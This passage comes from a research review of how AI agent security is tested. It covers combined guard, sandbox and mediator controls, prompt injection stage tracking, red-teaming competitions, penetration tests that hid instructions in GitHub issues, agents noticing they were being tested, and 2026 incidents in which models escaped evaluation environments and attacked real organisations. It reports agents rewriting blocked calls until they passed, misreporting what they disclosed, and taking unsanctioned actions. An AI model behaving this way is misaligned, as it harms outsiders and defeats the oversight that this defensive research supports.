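The detector used to measure the controls' effects can also fail. Some attacks in the 72-run study had the agent encode the secret before sending it. The detector, which the researchers had specified in advance, found five encoded disclosures. When the researchers later decoded the received data, they found three more, one with no controls and two with the guard alone.

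The correction changed the comparison between configurations. The original detector counted two harmful runs out of six for each of the guard alone and the combination with the mediator, so adding the sandbox seemed not to help. After the correction, the guard alone had four. The original counts also covered different kinds of harm, since the guard's two harmful runs were changes to protected files and the combination's two were disclosures.

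The success rates also did not show how the configurations differed. Under a strict check of the report's format, each of the six configurations in this study completed two of six legitimate runs. Some of the failures were only badly formatted reports, which occurred even with no controls. But the sandbox also blocked both legitimate uploads, and the history rule blocked ten separate actions. A company comparing only the success rates would wrongly conclude that the controls did not interfere with legitimate work.

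### The same test with existing tools

The main sets used a simple guard and sandbox written for the experiment. An 80-run follow-up used existing tools, with SafeAgents as the guard and OpenShell as the sandbox. SafeAgents scans proposed calls and passes some of them to a language model that acts as a judge. The follow-up also tested a guard and sandbox without a mediator, a configuration missing from the main sets. The main sets compared the sandbox alone with all three controls together, which adds the guard and the mediator at once, so their results don't isolate the mediator's effect.

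| Configuration | Harmful runs | Attack runs scored (12 planned) | Legitimate success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 10 | 12 | 4 of 4 |
| SafeAgents | 4 | 8 | 4 of 4 |
| OpenShell | 0 | 12 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, without a mediator | 0 | 9 | 2 of 4 |
| Both, with a mediator | 2 | 7 | 4 of 4 |

Adding the mediator raised legitimate success from two runs to four and harmful runs from zero to two. In both harmful runs, the mediator delivered an encoded copy of the complete file containing the secret. SafeAgents had let the requests through without calling its judge.

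In the 12 missing runs, the judge used up its limit of 256 output tokens before giving a usable verdict, so SafeAgents blocked the calls as a precaution. Singh and Srinivasa left these runs unscored because the blocks did not come from a judgement. If all 12 had been harmful, the count would be eight of 12 for SafeAgents alone and seven of 12 for SafeAgents combined with the mediator. When they raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and replayed all 18 requests that had reached the judge, it blocked every one. The replay included no legitimate requests, so it doesn't show how often the judge would block ordinary work.

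All these experiments used one locally run open-weight model, a few handwritten tasks and attacks that did not adapt to the defences. Finding no harm in $n$ independent runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

The bound is 19% for 14 runs and 8% for 36. The runs weren't independent, because each task appears twice. Counting each of the seven attack tasks in the smaller set only once raises its bound from 19% to about 35%. Half of that set's attack runs caused no harm even without controls, so they can't show that a control prevented anything. Singh and Srinivasa have not yet published the raw records, so outsiders cannot recompute the effects.

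The small samples seriously weaken the estimated rates but affect the main finding much less, because a single delivered secret is enough to show that approving a destination does not approve the content sent there.

### Faults in the handover between controls

In the upload study, an action bypassed one of the controls. An action can also pass through every control but be changed on the way. *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) gives the example of a gateway that approves a payment to a named merchant. An adapter, a component that translates requests for the next system, then replaces the merchant's name with an account number. If the adapter is faulty or an attacker controls it, the number may belong to the attacker. The payment still passes the later controls because it is of a permitted kind and has a valid signature, but the signature proves only which component wrote the request.

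CONTINUITY, the software that Zheng and Yang built, requires evidence for each such change, in this case a signed statement from a trusted directory that the account belongs to the merchant. Immediately before the payment, a final check confirms that the action is still the approved one and that the approval is still valid and unused.

Zheng and Yang tested the controls without a model, starting from a harmful action already proposed, so that a model's caution couldn't make the controls look better than they are. The test covers 32 types of fault in four areas of work, such as payments and email, with 20 variants of each combination, for a total of 2,560 attacks.

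The full system allowed no harmful effects. It completed all 700 legitimate tasks and referred all 200 ambiguous ones for further approval. The best of six weaker configurations, which combined a gateway with a permit tied to the final action, let 65.6% of the attacks through. It failed because the permit covered whatever action the adapter produced, and nothing checked that this action matched the one the gateway had approved.

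The attacks are far less varied than the number 2,560 suggests. The 65.6% equals 21 of the 32 fault types, and the other results are also consistent with each configuration stopping either every variant of a type or none. Zheng and Yang also chose the faults to test their own system's requirements and wrote the weaker configurations themselves. The perfect score is good evidence that the software does what its design requires, but the weaker configurations' percentages would have been different with a different set of faults.

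They also removed one check at a time and counted the faults that reappeared. When they removed the check that an action's authority never grows, no attacks got through, because other checks caught the same faults. A tester who used only this method might discard a control that serves as a backup.

The test cannot show how often a model would propose a harmful action or whether the trusted directory is correct. Zheng and Yang also list leakage through permitted text as a problem that CONTINUITY does not solve, and most of the disclosures in the upload study were of this kind.

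### Attacks made of ordinary steps

In *AGATE*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examine attacks in which each step looks routine. For example, a maintenance task might require an agent to copy a value from a local file into a record that outsiders can read, but the value is a password. The AGATE control, which is part of the harness, checks who authorised an action and where its data came from. It accepts an approval only from the operator's settings or the harness's own approval process, so the words "the user has approved this" in a document do not count as approval.

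The paper's figure of 153 attack chains is the size of its collection, not the number of attacks blocked. The collection includes chains that agents carried out and chains that they refused, and much of the testing took place without AGATE. The selection also sometimes favoured attacks that work. In the last three batches, for example, the researchers tried 20 candidates and kept the 14 that had succeeded on at least one platform.

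The closest test of AGATE's protection uses 12 scenarios with business tools, such as those for issuing refunds and sending messages. On OpenCode, where AGATE could only record its findings, the agent called the targeted tool in all 12 scenarios. On DeepSeek Harness, where AGATE could block calls, the agent called the targeted tool in two. This is weak evidence that blocking works, because the platforms also differ in other ways.

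One of those two calls was part of the legitimate task. In the other scenario, AGATE refused a request, the agent rewrote the arguments, and its new call to a simulated tool for deleting mail went through. Counting refusals would have scored that run as a success for AGATE.

AGATE also interrupted ordinary work. It refused eight actions across six of 11 legitimate file-processing scenarios. Five of the refusals occurred because the agent had reused text legitimately, which AGATE cannot distinguish from copying data out. Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of the tasks failed as a result. They also did not test AGATE's checks separately on one platform, or against an attacker who adapts to them.

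In one deployment, after they restricted the agent's ability to run programs, the number of attack chains that succeeded through its reading tools rose from three to eight. There was no matched comparison, so the restriction may not be the cause, but the increase is a good reason to retest every route after closing one. They also recorded an effect about 25 seconds after a tool had reported that it was finished. A check made as soon as the tool returned would have missed it.

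### Following an injection stage by stage

An attack success rate counts all failed attacks the same, whatever stage they reached. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang and Zhang (2026) put a unique token in each injection and recorded whether it appeared in something an agent read, whether an agent saved it to shared memory, whether another agent then read it, and whether it appeared in an outgoing tool call. They did 950 runs with five models, including runs without an attack.

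In one test, a reading agent summarises a web page and saves the summary to memory, and a reporting agent uses the summary to write an email. With GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek in both roles, the token reached the outgoing email every time. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the injection in every run, but none of their 40 summaries contained the token. In those runs, the reporting agent's attack success rate was zero because the attack never reached it.

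Wang and Zhang then used Claude Haiku only as the reporting agent and gave it GPT-4o-mini's summary of an attacked PDF. This time the token leaked in two of three runs. Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show why a company shouldn't assume that a model that resists attacks in one role will resist them in another.

Wang and Zhang also tested three defences, alone and together. One scans what an agent saves to memory, another looks for suspicious outgoing calls, and the third, spotlighting, marks untrusted text. In the relay and tool-reply tests with GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek, every attack succeeded against each defence and against all three combined. Their explanation is that each defence monitors a different channel from the one the injection uses.

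This explanation is plausible for the defence that inspects outgoing calls, since the injection arrives in an incoming reply. It does not explain why the memory scanner failed in the relay test, where an agent itself saved the injected text to memory. The scanner stopped every attack that arrived in a PDF, so the cause of its failure in the relay test remains unclear.

Task success was a poor indicator of whether an attack had succeeded. GPT-4o-mini completed 90% of its legitimate tasks while under attack, even though 53% of the attacks on it succeeded. In the upload study's smaller set, all 70 attack runs completed the user's task, including the 11 harmful ones.

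Like the upload study's detector, the method can miss an instruction that survives in a paraphrase after the token has disappeared. The last stage is only a tool call, so finding the token there does not prove delivery. The attacks were undisguised, all the tasks followed one pattern, and companies have since replaced most of the models with newer ones.

### Recognition, refusal, denial and recovery

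Stage tracking shows where an attack stopped, but a company also needs to know what stopped it. A test could report four outcomes separately:

- Recognition: the model identifies the injected text as an attack, for example by warning the user.
- Refusal: the model does not propose the harmful action.
- External denial: the model proposes the action, and a control outside the model stops it.
- Recovery: after a refusal or denial, the agent completes the legitimate task by permitted means, and no trace of the attack remains that could affect later work.

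A model can resist an attack without recognising it, and vice versa. The Claude models' summaries left the injection out, but the models may have dropped it because it was irrelevant to the summary, not because they recognised an attack.

Suppose an attacker makes 100 attacks on each of two platforms. On platform A, the model refuses 90 and the controls stop five of the other ten. On platform B, the model refuses 20 and the controls stop 75 of the other 80. Both platforms have an attack success rate of 5%. Then the attacker finds a wording that neither model refuses. If the controls stop the same share of unrefused attacks as before, the success rate rises to 50% on platform A and to about 6% on platform B.

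In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) gives a reason to continue the test after an action is denied. An agent that lacks permission to delete files may still hold the attacker's instruction in its memory and pass it to another agent that can delete them. Replacing the model would not remove the instruction, because it may be stored in memory, settings or an extension.

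Matsuoka also works through a hypothetical example of such spread between two kinds of agent. An infected agent of either kind infects, on average, fewer than one other agent of its own kind, so the infection would die out if each kind were tested separately. But each kind also infects the other, so when the two run together, the number of infected agents grows by a factor of 1.092 per step. Isolating the agents and limiting what they can store reduce the factor to 0.381.

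In the 72-run upload study, Singh and Srinivasa took a limited measure of recovery by counting the runs that completed the task without harm after a control refused something. Four of the eight runs with a refusal did so under the sandbox alone, and all four did so under the guard, sandbox and mediator together. They calculated these figures before correcting the detector, and did not check whether an injection remained in the agent's memory.

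### Designing a test of combined controls

A tester should run each control alone and then in the combination the company uses. The tester should also compare results with and without any component added to restore blocked work, such as the mediator. Testing every combination of $k$ components takes $2^k$ configurations, or eight for a guard, a sandbox and a mediator. Some of these make no sense in practice, but leaving out a sensible one can make it impossible to tell which component caused a result.

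The attacks should include sending forbidden content to a permitted destination, because the upload study's guard would have scored perfectly on a test with only forbidden destinations. The legitimate tasks should use the same routes as the attacks. Otherwise, a rule that closes a route completely will appear to block no legitimate work, as it would in a version of Boundary-Bench without any downloads.

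The tester can measure how much the detector misses by sending harmless test secrets to the receiving server in several known forms, including encoded ones, and counting how many the detector finds. Adding known events to a run checks a kernel sensor in a similar way. The tester should also publish how often each attack works with no controls, and list runs with missing verdicts separately from successful blocks.

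It helps to split the test into two parts. In the first, the tester feeds the same prepared harmful actions to every platform, as CONTINUITY and guardscope do. This makes the comparison between platforms fairer because the model does not influence the results. In the second, a real model faces the attacks. Only this part can show how often the model proposes harmful actions and what it does after a refusal, including whether it rewrites a blocked request until it gets through.

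## Tests and observations of live systems

In the experiments on combined controls, the researchers chose the controls, the tasks and the attackers. Companies make their own choices and seldom publish them. Evidence about agents in real use comes from surveys of the teams that run them and from security testers who attack a product with its owner's permission. Researchers have also reproduced parts of real use by inviting the public to attack agents or by simulating an office in detail. In 2026, several tests accidentally involved real systems.

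### How companies evaluate their agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. All the teams had agents in production or pilot use. The researchers also surveyed 306 people who build agents, and based their main results on the 86 responses that described deployed systems.

Of the 31 people who answered a survey question about how they evaluate their agents, 74% said that people check the work, 52% used a language model as a judge, and 42% used fixed rules. The paper's abstract overstates the first result when it says that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Respondents could choose several methods, so 74% is the share that use human evaluation at all. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 57% to 86% for that figure, and many respondents probably came from the researchers'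 own professional networks.

Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark, which helps explain why people do so much of the checking. These teams compared versions of the agent on live users, collected feedback and monitored the agent in use. One team changes the tools and the dialogue for each client, so a test written for one client would not fit the next. Four of the five teams that built a benchmark made it from material they already had, such as logs and support tickets.

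These methods work well for testing quality, because users notice bad answers. They work much less well for security, because a trial on live users can reveal a weakness only if someone attacks during the trial and someone else notices. The teams told Pan and colleagues that they currently put quality ahead of security and get most of their security from restrictions, such as read-only access or permissions that match the user's own. In the survey, 69% of the deployed agents retrieved confidential data.

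Deployed agents also had less freedom than most agents in benchmarks. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. A benchmark that lets an agent work alone for 50 steps gives an attacker more opportunities than many of these deployments did. These limits date from 2025, and companies may have loosened them as models improved.

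Some teams kept an old model running beside its replacement because the new one broke their prompts and workflows. A security score for a vendor's latest model may therefore describe a model that some customers don't use.

### The person who approves an action

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, reviewed 21 production systems as of April 2026, including Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Devin. For each of five security mechanisms, they counted how many of the systems had it and how many of the 59 academic papers in their review studied it.

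| Mechanism | What the user does | Systems (of 21) | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope settings | Sets limits, such as which folders the agent may open | 16 | 4 |
| Runtime approval | Accepts or rejects individual actions | 15 | 5 |
| Policy specification | Writes rules for the agent | 14 | 13 |
| Trust labels | Marks which sources of data to trust | 0 | 8 |
| Intent anchoring | Nothing, because a model compares each action with the user's request | 0 | 5 |

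Wang, Li and Tian take these counts as evidence that human participation is more reliable than automated checks, but the counts can't support that. Vendors may prefer approval prompts because they are cheap to build and make the user responsible for the outcome. Many customers may also switch off a mechanism that a vendor ships. The counts do show that a test without an approval step leaves out a control that most of these products have.

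Human approvers are difficult to simulate realistically in a test, because a person's attention depends on how much they have to approve. A single request to reorganise part of a program can produce dozens of approval prompts. The review compares these prompts with browser security warnings, more than 90% of which users clicked through without reading. Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which widens the agent's permissions, but no equivalent button to narrow them again.

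A reviewer who reads one prompt in ten and approves the rest unread will catch about 10% of harmful requests at best, however obvious they are. A test that shows volunteers three prompts, one of them malicious, would greatly overstate the protection. The test needs to mix harmful requests with as many routine ones as the reviewer would see on a normal day.

A cheaper method is to run the test twice without any people. In one run, a program approves every request, as in Shi and colleagues' test of Progent. In the other, it rejects every harmful request that reaches it. Results with a human reviewer should fall between the two. If a platform does well only in the second run, its safety depends mostly on its users' attention.

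### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, a security team tries to break into a system with the owner's permission. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research carried out in 2025 on unnamed proprietary agent products.

One product was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and proposes fixes. A developer starts the assistant by tagging a report. The testers had access to the source code and a diagram of the infrastructure, and they attacked a copy of the assistant in an isolated pre-production environment. They considered attacks by a contributor, who can only view the code and file reports, and by an owner, who can also change the code.

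The testers found that a contributor could attack the system through a bug report. They put instructions into the report in a form that GitHub doesn't display but the model reads, so the developer who tagged the report was approving text they couldn't see. The instructions could lead the assistant to propose a harmful fix, or to run programs of the attacker's choice on the server despite a filter meant to allow only safe commands. From the server, the testers reached internal storage that held copies of other projects. The monitoring system raised no alarm because the activity came from a trusted internal service.

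The assistant's developers had expected other safeguards to make up for weaknesses in the agent. They treated the tag as the user's consent to anything the assistant then did. They also assumed that their cloud infrastructure would be secure enough for an agent because it had been secure enough for ordinary applications. A benchmark that stopped when the model requested a command would have missed the exposed storage and the silent monitoring.

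The other product lets customers build their own agents. With an ordinary customer's access, the testers used the platform's programming tools to run commands on the machine that hosted the agents. In one case the model identified the code as potentially unsafe and ran it anyway. Another route went through a debugging screen that doesn't involve the model, so a more cautious model would not have blocked it. The environment allowed unrestricted outgoing connections, and files from earlier sessions stayed in storage, where another customer might have found them.

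Penetration tests produce a list of weaknesses rather than a success rate. Two products are too few to show how common these weaknesses are, and a team with different skills might have found others. The method is therefore useful for improving one platform but poorly suited to ranking several.

To see whether agents had become more secure since 2025, Eykholt and colleagues also examined the design of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, as it stood in February 2026. OpenClaw had several layers of defence, but by default its main session ran outside the sandbox, typically with all the privileges of the user's account. Its permission rules also applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which level took precedence, so an owner could write a policy that passed an automatic audit but didn't do what the owner meant. These findings are useful evidence about OpenClaw, but only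 a retest of the two products from 2025 could show whether they have improved.

Because penetration tests need skilled people, some companies sell software that attacks an agent automatically and reports what it finds. *GreyZone* (2026), from November, is a benchmark for that software. It has ten agent applications, all by independent developers, and 46 attack scenarios. Each scenario states the security policy, the attacker's objective and the limits on what the attacker may do. The benchmark's creators have published two case studies, in which a tool called Promptfoo attacked two of the applications. They found that an agent's individual replies were not enough to judge whether an attack had worked. They have yet to publish a comparison of different tools.

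### Public competitions

A public competition brings in far more attackers than a penetration test, although the agents usually work with simulated tools. Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of models, held such a competition in March and April 2025 with sponsorship from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 models in 44 scenarios. Each agent's instructions contained rules, such as one that barred a medical clerk's agent from opening the records of any patient except the current user.

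The participants made about 1.8 million attempts, which produced more than 62,000 policy violations. They got every model to produce every type of behaviour they were asked to elicit. About 3.4% of attempts succeeded, but the paper reports an average success rate of 12.7%, probably because it calculates the rate per user session, and a session can contain several attempts. The rate was 27.1% for indirect prompt injections and 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the conversation.

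The organisers then tried successful attacks on other models. Attacks that succeeded against a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. The organisers selected 4,700 of the successful attacks as a benchmark. One attempt per behaviour succeeded for between 20% and 60% of the behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attempts succeeded for nearly all of them on most models. These figures apply to an attacker who already has a collection of proven attacks. Andy Zou of Gray Swan said in a talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security* (2025), that the attacks also work on production systems, but he gave no figures.

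Gray Swan's later competition used only indirect injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each participant, so that people would not concentrate on a famous or supposedly weak model. This makes the comparison fairer than in a contest where participants know which model they are attacking.

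In the later competition, most attacks had to both cause a harmful action and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply, so its lower rates don't show that agents had become safer. About 16% of the attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro caused the harmful action, and about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which gives the 8.5%. The 16% matters to a company using the agent, because an action such as deleting its records does harm whether or not the agent mentions it.

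Dziemian and colleagues also measured how well attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus. Across the whole set, the success rate was 2.5% against Opus and 53% against Qwen. Part of that gap arises because fewer than 2% of the attacks came from attempts on Opus. A fixed test built from attacks on weak models will therefore overstate the security of strong ones.

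The participants could see the whole conversation before they wrote the injection, and they knew the exact action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know this much. However, each attack had to work in a single turn, while a real attacker may be able to watch the agent's response and try again. At a success rate of 0.5%, an attacker needs about 200 attempts on average, which is not many if each attempt is an email.

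### Office work with no attacker

Agents can also leak data when nobody attacks them. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, reports a joint test from June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea. The institutes wrote 12 scenarios based on common uses of agents, such as processing a refund, preparing for a new employee's arrival and booking a flight. Each institute separately ran every scenario ten times with each of three agents, using its own harness and tools, for a total of 720 runs.

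In one scenario, an assistant has to arrange a meeting with a partner company and email everyone a summary of the last one. The notes from that meeting also say the assistant's employer is thinking of suing the partner. The assistant should remind its own side about this but leave it out of anything the partner will receive. After each run, a language model checks the record against a list of yes-or-no criteria, some for correctness and some for safety.

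The agents met most of the criteria. Depending on the agent, the scenarios and the institute, they met 74% to 94% of those for correctness and 80% to 100% of those for safety. But one missed criterion can be a serious leak, and no agent was fully correct and fully safe throughout. The table gives the percentage of runs that met every criterion. (The institutes call the agents A, B and C.)

| Agent | Singapore's scenarios, run in Singapore | Singapore's scenarios, run in Korea | Korea's scenarios, run in Singapore | Korea's scenarios, run in Korea |
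|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7 | 15.0 | 21.4 | 20.0 |
| B | 58.3 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 31.7 |
| C | 23.3 | 26.7 | 19.2 | 18.3 |

Agent B's result on Singapore's scenarios depended heavily on which institute ran the test. The gap came from correctness, since the share of fully safe runs hardly changed (100% in Singapore and 98.3% in Korea). The institutes' set-ups differed in several ways. For example, the agent talked directly with a simulated user in Singapore, while in Korea it had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Singapore also excluded 17 runs that reached its step limit, while Korea excluded none. Because the institutes didn't vary these details one at a time, it is unclear which ones mattered.

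The ranking of the three agents was more stable than their scores, and on each set of scenarios it was the same at both institutes. This is encouraging for comparing platforms, although three agents are very few and the ranking differed on some measures. On Korea's scenarios, for example, agent B met the largest share of correctness criteria when Singapore ran them, and agent A did when Korea ran them.

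Here too, agents could complete the task and still behave unsafely. In one of Singapore's scenarios, a pushy customer asks about a late delivery and demands supplier details that the agent is not allowed to share. In Singapore's runs of this scenario, agents A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety criterion in every run.

Baek and colleagues also accounted for agents that look safe only because they fail early, as WebVoyager did in ST-WebAgentBench. When the risky step didn't happen, the judge marked the safety criterion "not applicable" and left it out of the score, so the agent got no credit for it. The share of such criteria was usually small, but it reached 19.1% for agent C in Korea's runs of its own scenarios.

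The agents sometimes gave false reports of what they had done, as in the upload study. In one refund case, an agent noted that it must not tell the customer about an internal risk flag. It then told the customer about the flag and reported that it had not, so a tester who read only the final report would have recorded a pass.

People checked a tenth of the judge's work and agreed with it on 99.3% of the criteria in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The simulated users were less reliable. Some invented booking details, which the agent then relied on. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started to behave like an assistant and offered to do the agent's job.

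### When an agent treats the test as a test

To make their environments convincing, the two institutes wrote plausible data, adjusted dates to fit the story, and hid addresses that would show a website was running on a local machine. Even so, some agents in the flight-booking scenario wrote that they were in a test. One got an error when it entered the card details, wrote that the site looked like a demonstration, and searched for a test payment button. Another couldn't open the booking site, so it made up a reservation "since this is a demo/test environment" and added the flights to the calendar. Such statements were rare, and the reviewers found them only in this scenario.

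Such awareness weakens a test because the agent may behave differently when it has no reason to suspect one. Suppose an agent recognises the test in a share $d$ of runs, and that it breaks the policy at a rate $p_a$ when it is aware and $p_u$ when it is not. The test measures

$$p_{\text{test}} = d\,p_a + (1-d)\,p_u$$

but the company wants to know $p_u$. If $p_u$ is 10%, $p_a$ is 2% and the agent recognises 80% of the tests, the measured rate is 3.6%. A second agent that behaves just as badly in real work but never recognises a test would score 10%. A buyer would choose the first one for no good reason. The error can also go the other way, as with the invented reservation, when an agent takes less care because it treats the consequences as unreal.

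The tester can't easily correct for this, because $d$ is unknown. Counting the runs in which the agent writes that it is in a test gives only a minimum, since a model can act on a suspicion without stating it. Leaving those runs out creates another bias. In both examples above, the agent's suspicion followed an obstacle, so the exclusion would remove harder runs and make the agent look more capable.

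A better remedy is to use records of real work. The tester takes a recorded session, removes private data, places an injection where an outsider could have written it, and lets the agent continue from that point. The later Gray Swan competition did part of this by starting its coding scenarios with conversations adapted from authentic sessions with coding tools. Attacks succeeded in 2.5% of attempts in those scenarios, compared with 4.8% in the scenarios with other tools. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding sessions may have looked more like the models' safety training. The two groups also had different tasks and attacks, so the authentic material may not have contributed to the gap.

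Replay works well for one turn. After that, the agent may do something that nobody did in the original session, so the record contains no reply to it. The tester then has to simulate the reply, which reintroduces artificial details. Replacing private data also introduces them if the new names and numbers look fake.

### Tests that reached real organisations

An agent's actions can also have real consequences even during a test. In July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each discovered that agents had acted against real organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. In these evaluations, testers ask an agent to break into a practice target to find out how capable it is.

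OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's systems (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests*, 2026).

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it disclosed three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports six affected runs in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents*.

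According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside company that tests its models, had left the test environment connected to the internet, so the models could reach real systems without breaking out. In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on a public site, where it stayed for about an hour.

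Six of the 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, reached somebody's real systems. At that rate, a developer that does 100,000 similar runs should expect about four to do so.

Anthropic paused its cybersecurity evaluations and investigated the incidents with Irregular and METR, an independent evaluator. The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing* lists the changes Anthropic planned before testing resumed, including stronger containment, wider monitoring of transcripts and closer oversight of environments that outside testers run.

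AISI's case began with a decision to allow internet access. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine evaluation. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of the discovery, although the activity had started on 25 July. In 10 of 122 runs, agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, some of which targeted real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that, of the seven models tested, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

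Ten runs in 122 is 8%, a much higher rate than Anthropic's, but the two figures measure different things. AISI gave its agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' full capability. Anthropic's total includes every run in which a model could have got online, whether or not it did. Some of AISI's agents also left behind accounts and materials that later agents could use, so its 122 runs may not have been independent.

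The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that the agents had not been told explicitly what was off limits. The testers had a policy about acceptable targets, but they didn't give it to the agents, and no control enforced it. They could apply it only afterwards, when they counted the violations. That is normal in a simulation, but these agents were on the live internet, so the violations had already affected someone by the time they were counted.

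It is also uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, according to AISI's technical report, which Willison quotes on his weblog. If the model took them for part of the exercise, the incident is weaker evidence of how it would treat people it knew to be real, although the effect on the people it targeted would have been the same.

On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its evaluations and the work that remained. A few days earlier, it had reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than OpenAI's previous models. AISI measured this in simulations, which can't hurt outsiders but don't show whether the model would act the same way on real systems.

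Testers can avoid some of this conflict by attacking a private copy of a real product, as IBM's team did. The Singapore and Korean institutes ran most of their services on local machines, and connected to a real Slack workspace only because Slack is difficult to reproduce. Before each run, testers can also try connections that should fail, as Boundary-Bench does. This check might have revealed that Irregular's environment was online. If the test needs the live internet, testers can limit the agent to a list of approved sites and have someone with the authority to stop the run watch the outgoing traffic. But a list of sites is not enough by itself, as the upload study showed. In Anthropic's case, the malicious package went to a legitimate public site that a tester would probably approve, because programmers download software from it every day.

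## Security figures in developers' own reports

Anthropic and OpenAI publish many of their pre-release test results in a system card, a long report released with the model. These cards often contain the only first-hand figures on prompt injection that a buyer can get. In June 2026, the technology news site VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that no two measured the same thing. The table includes figures for the models Anthropic and OpenAI have released since then.

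| Developer and system | Published result | Setting | Attacks | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.08% with the strongest ones | Web browser | By professional attackers, ten attempts per environment | Attempts that succeed |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% without safeguards, 0% with the strongest ones | The same | The same | The same |
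| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | 0.963 | Connectors | Already known | Robustness (higher is better) |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | 99.79% | Agents reading outside content | By OpenAI's attacking model | Queries in which the model resists |
| Google, Gemini 3 | No rate | None | None | Nothing |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | 17.6% without the guardrails, 1.75% with them | AgentDojo | From a public benchmark | Cases in which the attacker's goal is met |

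The two Anthropic rows come from the company's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and apply to models with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts). VentureBeat, citing the May card, reported an attack success rate of 0.5% for Opus 4.8 with safeguards. The July card gives the same 31.5% rate without safeguards but 0.08% with them. That is one success in 1,290 attempts, where a 0.5% rate would mean about six. Anthropic probably changed the safeguards between the two tests.

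OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 against known attacks on connectors, which link an assistant to a user's other services, such as email. The model scored 0.963, and subtracting that from one gives a failure rate of 3.7%. The previous model, GPT-5.4, scored 0.998, a failure rate of 0.2%, so attacks succeeded about 18 times as often against GPT-5.5. The 3.7% can't be compared with Anthropic's 31.5%, because in Anthropic's test people wrote attacks for a browser.

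Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet and claimed that it resisted prompt injections better than earlier models, but published no attack success rate. Its separate safety report describes deliberate attacks by testers in several areas, but not prompt injection. Meta reported a 1.75% attack success rate on AgentDojo for a model protected by two guardrails, a classifier called PromptGuard 2 and an auditor called AlignmentCheck. Other defences with rates near zero on AgentDojo did much worse in the MetaPI experiments, where Wang and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, so Meta's figure is weak evidence of how its guardrails would perform against a determined attacker.

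### The same model on different surfaces

Anthropic reports its results by surface, the type of environment the agent works in. VentureBeat highlighted how widely the results varied in the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a graphical desktop, where the agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded without safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the attacker succeeded 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

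In *AI agent governance* (2026), WorkOS, which sells access controls, attributes the whole gap to the actions available to the agent. Anthropic's figures can't establish this, because the tasks and the form in which the agent encountered the injected text also differed. Coding environments aren't safe in general, since attacks on Opus 4.8, a later model, succeeded in 7.03% of coding attempts. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic acknowledged Opus 4.8 was less resistant than Opus 4.7 in coding, so part of the increase since Opus 4.6 may be real, but the scenarios and the attacker may also have changed.

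The July card allows a cleaner comparison because it covers four models on the same surfaces. These rates are with extended thinking and without safeguards. The first three columns of figures give the percentage of attempts that succeeded, and the last gives the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts on a Gray Swan test.

| Model | Coding | Graphical desktop | Browser | Gray Swan test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
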